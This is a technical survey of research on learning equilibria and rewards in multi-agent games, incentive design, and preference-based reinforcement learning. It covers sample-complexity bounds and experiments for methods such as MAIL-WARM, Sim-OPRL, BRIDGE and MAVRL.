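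The result requires experts to make exactly the kind of mistakes assumed. Freihaut and Ramponi also treat the regularised equilibrium as unique, which requires λ to be large enough. In the coordination game with λ = 0.25 for both players, both almost always choose A in one equilibrium, while in another each chooses B about 97% of the time. Weak regularisation can thus allow several equilibria again, but making it strong means assuming rather erratic experts. Regularisation did help in their simulations of simple games. The recovered rewards correlated much better with the true rewards and created no new equilibria in which players choose a fixed action.

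In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider one-shot games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They prove that in some games, no amount of data on responses to a single leader policy is enough for the leader to plan well. Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy to get the most informative responses. The leader's loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of responses observed, and this is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat methods that had the advantage of sampling from a known equilibrium.

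### How much data a copy needs

Copying recorded play can also lead to an equilibrium, and it may be more efficient than inferring a reward if the recordings cover enough of the game. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) gave the first bounds on the number of demonstrations needed for a small Nash gap. Their main results are for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

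The recordings show how well the copy matches the experts in states the experts visit, but the Nash gap depends on its behaviour in states where a deviating opponent would take it. Let d(μ, ν; s) be the discounted share of time that policies μ and ν spend in state s. With expert policies μᴱ and νᴱ and copies μ̂ and ν̂, the deviation concentrability coefficient is

C = max d(μ, νᴱ; s) / d(μᴱ, νᴱ; s) + max d(μᴱ, ν; s) / d(μᴱ, νᴱ; s).

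The first maximum is over all states s and all best responses μ to the copy ν̂, and the second is over all states and all best responses ν to μ̂. If the experts spend 1% of their time in some state and a deviation raises this to 20%, the ratio there is 20. If a deviation reaches a state the experts never visit, C is infinite, as in the example of the guard who always searches upstairs.

With N recorded trajectories, behavioural cloning has a Nash gap of at most order C/(1 − γ)² · √(SA/N), where A is now the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. When C is finite, the gap shrinks at the usual statistical rate of 1/√N. When C is infinite, the gap in some games stays constant however much data the learner has, even if the learner knows the dynamics. The bound requires the experts to cover only the states that matter for deviations, rather than every state as in earlier theory.

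A learner that can query the experts during training can avoid the coefficient. Freihaut and colleagues proposed two algorithms in which the learner queries what the experts would do in the states it reaches. MAIL-BRO uses an oracle that computes a best response to any given policy, and needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ queries for a Nash gap of ε. MURMAIL replaces the oracle with a search for behaviour that exposes the learner's uncertainty, but its query bound is higher, on the order of ε⁻⁸.

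The following year the team improved on both results in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The paper first examines which deviations the recordings must cover. Covering only those that would make sense against the real experts is not enough, as the guard example shows. An intruder who enters the building loses 1 on average against the expert guard, so no sensible deviation goes inside. Entering becomes profitable only against a bad copy of the guard. The recordings must therefore cover best responses to any policy the learner might produce, and the coefficient for this larger set is C_max. If C_max is infinite, there are games with H steps in which every method without queries has an expected Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60.

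If C_max is finite, every such method needs at least order C_max/ε² recordings in the worst case. The proof uses a three-state game much like the guard's. Two versions of the game differ by ε in the value of a state that the experts rarely visit, and telling them apart takes about 1/ε² observations there. If the experts reach that state only once in C_max games, the learner needs C_max times as many recordings. Behavioural cloning needs at most order C_max²/ε², so no method without queries can improve on its dependence on ε, though one might improve on the other factors.

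When the learner can query the experts, a new algorithm called MAIL-WARM also achieves a rate of ε⁻², with no dependence on C_max. It begins with a warm-up in which it ignores the game's rewards and learns, for each state and time step, how to reach that state while the opponent plays the expert policy. This lets it query the experts in states they would seldom reach themselves.

| Method | Access to the experts | Dependence on ε | At ε = 0.1, ignoring other factors |
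|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings, with finite C_max | ε⁻² | 100 |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries, plus a best-response oracle | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| MURMAIL | Queries | ε⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | ε⁻² | 100 |

The other factors in the bounds can be large. MAIL-WARM's bound is of order H⁷S³A³/ε², and cloning's is H⁴SA·C_max²/ε². Ignoring constants, in a game with ten steps, ten states and two actions per player, MAIL-WARM has the better guarantee only if C_max exceeds about 630. Its advantage is clearest when the recordings miss important states entirely. This matches simulations by Freihaut and colleagues, in which cloning failed in settings such as grid worlds and MAIL-WARM beat the earlier query-based algorithms.

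### Similar states and dominant strategies

These bounds assume that states are unrelated, so they are of little use for a game like Connect4, where most positions never appear in the recordings. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to linear Markov games. Each player has a list of d features for every state and action, and when the other player follows the expert policy, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. A learner can then use what it saw in one state to act in another with similar features.

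The new coefficient compares the average features along a deviation with the variety of features in the recordings. It is never larger than C_max and can be finite even when C_max is infinite. If every state and action has the same feature, the coefficient is 1, its smallest possible value. But such features would fit almost no real game, because they cannot distinguish a good move from a bad one. Useful features have to capture only the differences that matter, and the theory assumes that a list of such features is already available.

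Viano and colleagues also give a query algorithm whose sample complexity depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A version with neural networks clearly outperformed behavioural cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4. This suggests that the approach works beyond tiny grids, though the theorem covers only the linear case, not the neural version.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, examined the same difficulty without queries. If the experts visit every state and the learned policies exactly match how often they take each action in each state, the learned policies are the experts' equilibrium. If either condition fails, the learned policies can be far from an equilibrium. In one three-state cooperative game, they visit every state exactly as often as the experts but take different actions, and get −1 per step instead of an average of 2/3. With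 γ = 0.9, the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − 0.9), or about 17. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr also showed that in general games it is hard to compute a tight estimate of the Nash gap from the imitation error, even when the rewards and dynamics are known.

Bergerault and colleagues' positive result requires each expert to play a dominant strategy, a policy that is best whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A is dominant, so a player has no reason to abandon it when the other player's copy makes a mistake. For n such experts and a cloning error of ε, the Nash gap is at most of order nε/(1 − γ)². Coordination games and the guard's game do not meet this condition, but they extend the result to games in which best responses change only gradually as the other players' policies change. They argue that entropy regularisation encourages such gradual change.

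### Known rewards and shared safety limits

Even agents who know their rewards can struggle to find an equilibrium if they share a safety constraint. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) studied games in which one common function, the potential, tracks how much any agent gains by changing its policy alone. With a single agent, a standard approach is to subtract a penalty for risk from the reward and adjust the penalty until the agent obeys the limit. Alatur and colleagues show that this can fail with several agents. Suppose two robots each get 1 for entering a corridor together, 0 if both wait and −10 if only one enters. Entering together creates one unit of risk, and the average must not exceed 0.5. With a penalty of 1 per unit of risk, entering together and waiting are equally good, so the robots may switch between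 the two and break the limit whenever they enter. The best safe policy for robots that choose independently is to wait. In the team's algorithm, agents instead take turns improving their own policies within the limits while the others keep theirs fixed. They prove that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in games with finitely many states, actions and steps. For unknown environments, they also bound the number of samples needed, and under further assumptions the agents stay within the limits while they learn.

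## Learning from preferences and designing incentives, 2021–2026

The agents in a Markov game act under fixed rules, but sometimes one party can change the rules for the others. For example, a supermarket owner can rearrange the shelves to increase profits, while customers want to buy a few things and leave quickly. In *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues studied how the owner can find the best layout without knowing what the customers want.

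### Setting the rules for other agents

In each episode, a configurator picks one of M environments, which differ in their transition probabilities. The agent responds with a policy that is optimal for its own reward. The configurator tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total return it loses by not using the best environment from the start. Under UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown average payoffs, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

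Ramponi and colleagues stop this growth by using the agent's actions as evidence. In each environment, their algorithm records what the agent does the first time it reaches each state at each time step. Where there is no record, the algorithm assumes that the agent will do whatever suits the configurator best, then picks the most promising environment. One observation is enough to correct a wrong assumption, so the regret never exceeds order MH³S² if the agent doesn't randomise. A variant also uses noisy observations of the agent's reward. Because the agent has the same reward everywhere, its behaviour in one environment helps predict its behaviour in the others, and the regret bound no longer depends on M. This bound requires the agent to have some chance of reaching every state in every environment. In simulations with up to 100 environments, both versions had much lower regret than UCB1.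 The team acknowledged that methods for steering people's behaviour could do harm, for instance in marketing.

Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, replaced the list of environments with adjustable numbers, such as tax rates, and allowed many followers with different goals. The leader chooses x, and chance supplies a context ξ, such as which household is responding. There are two nested problems:

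- Upper problem: choose x to minimise F(x) = E[f(x, π*, ξ)], the leader's expected loss.
- Lower problem: given x and ξ, the follower's policy π* maximises its own return with entropy regularisation of weight λ.

To improve x, the leader needs to know how the follower's policy will change. The regularisation makes this possible because the follower's action probabilities, proportional to exp(Q/λ), vary smoothly with x:

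dπ*(a|s)/dx = (1/λ) π*(a|s) · dA(s, a)/dx,

where A(s, a) is the action value minus its average under the policy. If x affects only rewards, the leader can estimate the last factor by watching the follower's trajectories and adding up, with discounting, how much x changes the reward at each step. The leader doesn't need to know how the follower learned its policy.

Suppose a follower is indifferent between two actions and is then offered a bonus x for the first. With λ = 1, the derivative of the first action's probability with respect to x is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at x = 0, so a bonus of 0.1 raises that probability from 50% to about 52.5%. With λ = 0.1, the same bonus raises it to about 73%. As λ approaches zero, the response becomes a sudden jump and the gradient stops being useful.

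Thoma and colleagues prove that after T updates the expected squared size of the leader's gradient is of order 1/√T, if the followers' policies are close enough to optimal. The leader therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though it may not be the best choice overall. In one gridworld setting, their algorithm escaped a poor solution that trapped two other methods, but in most of the nine settings all three did about equally well. In a tax simulation, it raised social welfare by about 25%, and a method that didn't use gradients reached a similar level more slowly.

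RLHF fits this framework. The upper problem is to find the reward that best predicts human comparisons, and the lower problem is to train a policy on that reward. The two are linked because people compare trajectories that the trained policy produces, so changing the reward also changes the comparisons. A developer who fits a reward once to a fixed set of comparisons ignores this link. The link also raises the practical question of what behaviour people should be asked to compare. Thoma and colleagues did not test their algorithm on RLHF.

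### Choosing what to ask

The question is hardest when the learner cannot try anything out. A hospital has records of past treatments and clinicians who can judge outcomes, but it cannot let a program experiment on patients. For such cases, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a team that includes Ramponi, proposed an algorithm called Sim-OPRL. It works as follows:

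1. Fit a model of the environment's dynamics to the records, and estimate where the model is unreliable.
2. List the policies that would be optimal under some reward consistent with the answers so far, avoiding behaviour that the records cover poorly.
3. Pick the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, simulate a trajectory from each, and ask an expert which is better.
4. Update the reward and repeat until the budget of questions runs out.
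5. Return the policy with the best estimated return after subtracting penalties for uncertainty about both the reward and the dynamics.

The algorithm is optimistic about rewards when it chooses questions, because an answer can show whether a promising policy is good. It is pessimistic about dynamics because answers give no information about them. For example, a clinician who prefers one simulated recovery to another gives no evidence that the treatment would produce the preferred one. At the end, the algorithm is pessimistic about both rewards and dynamics because it can ask no more questions.

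Suppose treatment A could be worth anything from 0 to 10, B from 4 to 6, and C and D each from −10 to 3. Sim-OPRL would request a comparison of A and B, because C and D are both worth less than B. A method based only on uncertainty would compare C and D instead, because their order is the most uncertain. If no more comparisons were available, Sim-OPRL would choose B, which has the highest guaranteed value, 4.

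With high probability, the loss compared with the optimal policy is at most of order

ε_T + κ √(log(N_R/δ) / N_p),

where N_p is the number of comparisons, N_R measures how many different rewards the learner considers, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The term ε_T comes from errors in the dynamics. It shrinks with more records but grows if they cover the optimal policy poorly. To bring the loss down to ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/(ε − ε_T)² comparisons. For a target of 20, improving the model so that ε_T falls from 15 to 10 therefore cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of four.

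The factor κ can be very large because near-certain answers reveal little about how much two returns differ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 5 if returns lie between 0 and 1, but about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for deciding how much data to collect.

Pace and colleagues compared Sim-OPRL with an earlier approach that picks the most uncertain pairs of recorded trajectories. The bound for that approach has an additional factor for how well the recorded trajectories cover the optimal policy's rewards, which can be very large. The table gives the average number of comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the optimal policy on a 0-to-100 scale. The last column is for a method that can act in the real environment.

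| Task | Uncertain pairs from the records | Sim-OPRL | With access to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The advantage is modest in three of the tasks and large in the other two. In the sepsis task, access to the environment cut the number of comparisons by another two-thirds, which shows how much a learner loses by relying on a model. Sim-OPRL can collect preferences about behaviour that appears in no record, and clinicians don't have to see real patients' data. But it requires them to judge artificial cases as reliably as real ones.

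*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also looks for information about the best policy, but it picks pairs from the records instead of using artificial cases. It trains several reward models, computes the values each implies, and chooses the two trajectories whose difference in value varies most across the models. To limit the effect of errors in the learned reward, it also plans less far ahead where its value estimates vary more. With ten comparisons per task, it averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, against 57.0 for the best alternative tested and 30.4 for a method based on disagreement between reward models.

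Yang and colleagues do not include Sim-OPRL in their main experiments, and the two papers measure different things, so it is unclear which method needs fewer answers. Their theorem covers an idealised version of their method that generates new trajectories from selected policies, but the practical version has to use the pairs in the records.

### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations can reduce the number of questions further by ruling out most policies in advance. OpenAI trained ChatGPT first to imitate good answers and then with RLHF. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) gave what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of combining demonstrations with preferences when the learner never sees a reward.

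Their algorithm, BRIDGE, uses n demonstrations to clone the expert and estimate the dynamics. It then keeps only policies whose trajectory distributions would be close to the clone's. The allowed distance shrinks like 1/√n, but in the theory it is large enough that the expert's policy almost certainly remains in the set. In each of T rounds, the algorithm runs the two remaining policies it can learn most from, receives a judgment of which result is better, and discards policies that can no longer be the best.

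Ignoring other factors, the regret is at most of order

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n γ_min),

where γ_min is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that it ever visits at a given time step. With 100 rounds, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 cuts the first term by a factor of about five and the second by a factor of ten. Rare behaviour is costly. If the expert performs some manoeuvre only once in 10,000 runs, the second term is 100 times larger than it would be with γ_min = 1.

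For a fixed number of rounds, the regret approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, which makes this result less impressive, since a learner with unlimited demonstrations would hardly need preferences. In the theory, preferences only correct the learner's errors in imitating the expert. If the expert is mediocre, the best policy may lie outside the set the learner searches, in which case no number of comparisons will find it.

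In two small discrete tasks and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or preference learning alone. Macuglia and colleagues found that the results depended on the size of the set and on the features used to describe trajectories. Features closer to the true reward helped considerably, but in practice the designer has to choose them without knowing that reward.

### One reward behind four kinds of feedback

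BRIDGE uses demonstrations to limit the search but not to learn the reward. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, again with Ramponi, 2026) treats every kind of feedback as evidence about one hidden reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how many comparisons are worth as much as one demonstration, as in methods that add up separate training losses.

Their method needs a likelihood for each kind of feedback, a formula for how probable the observed response would be under a given reward:

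- **Preferences** follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter for how consistent the annotator is.
- **Demonstrations** come from an expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.
- **Ratings** depend on thresholds. The annotator perceives the return with some noise and reports which interval it falls into. With three grades and thresholds at 0 and 2, a trajectory with return 1 gets the middle grade about 46% of the time and each of the others about 27%.
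- **Stops** become more likely as mistakes accumulate. The chance of a stop at step τ is 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δ_t), where Δ_t is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one. With λ = ρ = 0.5, a mistake of size 1 leads to an immediate stop 39% of the time. If the supervisor lets it pass, the chance at the next step is 22% after a perfect action and 53% after another such mistake.

Bayes' rule multiplies these likelihoods. Suppose two rewards are equally plausible at first. A comparison has probability 0.73 under the first and 0.5 under the second, and a stop has probability 0.39 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The odds for the first reward are then 1.46 × 3.9, or about 5.7 to 1. The stop changes the odds more than the comparison does because its probability differs more between the two rewards.

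An exact calculation over all possible rewards is infeasible, so MAVRL trains a neural network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. A second network estimates action values, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops require. A single objective adds the log-likelihoods of all the feedback and penalises both departures from a simple prior distribution and disagreement between the two networks. The objective no longer needs weights between feedback types, but the assumed noise levels have a similar effect, since a more consistent annotator's answers count for more. This is still an improvement, because researchers can measure an annotator's consistency.

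Baur and colleagues used only simulated feedback in their experiments, not human judgments. In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and random behaviour scores 0.

| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
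| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combination is the most dependable choice, but it also had the most data. When the team held the total amount of feedback fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the three control tasks at the bottom of the table. On the grids, a single informative type often did better than a combination. In LunarLander, adding other feedback to demonstrations lowered the score. More evidence should not usually worsen the results of exact Bayesian inference with correct likelihoods, so the approximations in training are a likely cause. Joint training did much better than averaging separately trained rewards, which scored 59.9 in LunarLander.

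The team also tested whether the learned rewards transferred to changed environments by training new policies on them there. Feedback about behaviour the expert avoids should help with this. When actions became less reliable on the grids, and when the pendulum's proportions changed in Acrobot, rewards from all four feedback types held up better than cloning or most single types. With stronger gravity and wind in LunarLander, cloning failed badly, while rewards from demonstrations alone or from all four types remained fairly robust.

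### When people do not fit the model

All these methods assume that human judgment follows a formula, but real people may not follow it. Baur and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on the grids by making one type of feedback noisier than the model assumed, or otherwise miscalibrated. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, the combination kept at least 90% of its score when the faulty type was preferences, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was demonstrations. The other types can therefore compensate for a faulty one, unless it is the one the model relies on most.

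These tests varied the amount of noise and how well the settings matched it, but human judgments can also have a structure that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No assignment of scores can reproduce this. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. More data will only make the learner more confident in that wrong prediction. Sim-OPRL's caution doesn't protect against this error, because it depends on how much the possible rewards differ, and they are all based on the same formula.

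In *Doubly robust alignment for large language models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that many RLHF algorithms are highly sensitive to errors in the preference model. Their algorithm uses both a preference model and a reference policy, which is typically the language model before preference training. With enough data, it reaches the right answer if either one is correct, which is useful to developers who know their reference policy well. The guarantees for Sim-OPRL and BRIDGE have no such fallback. If someone finds a better formula for any type of feedback, MAVRL can use it without other changes to the method.

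### Preferences in games

The choice of comparisons matters even more when there are several agents, who may have different preferences. This is the setting of Ramponi's Starting Grant, and other groups have begun to work out what data it requires. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider a fixed set of recorded trajectories with a separate judgment for each agent. They prove that learning an equilibrium requires data that cover more than the equilibrium itself, and that also covering every deviation by a single agent is sufficient.

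In a one-shot game where both players always choose A, for example, every recorded outcome is the same, so comparing them reveals nothing. To confirm that neither player would gain by switching, someone has to compare the usual outcome with the one where only the first player chooses B and the one where only the second does, but not with the one where both do. As in imitation, the learner needs evidence about moves that good players rarely make. In experiments on simple multi-agent tasks and the cooking game Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues found that adding even trivial trajectories to expert ones improved results significantly. The algorithm in their proof is too slow to use, so the experiments used a simpler one without the guarantee.

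In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Nika, Mandal and colleagues allowed a fraction ε of the data to be wrong in any way, including through deliberate manipulation. If the data cover all relevant policies well, the bound on the Nash gap due to corruption is nearly proportional to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and deviations by single agents, the bound is of order √ε. Ignoring constants, 1% corruption adds about 0.01 to the bound in the first case and about 0.1 in the second.

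Both methods require infeasible amounts of computation. Nika and colleagues found a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents follow a shared random plan and none gains by opting out in advance. Its error is also of order √ε. These results protect against a small number of bad judgments, however strange, but much less against a bias that most annotators share, because ε is then large.
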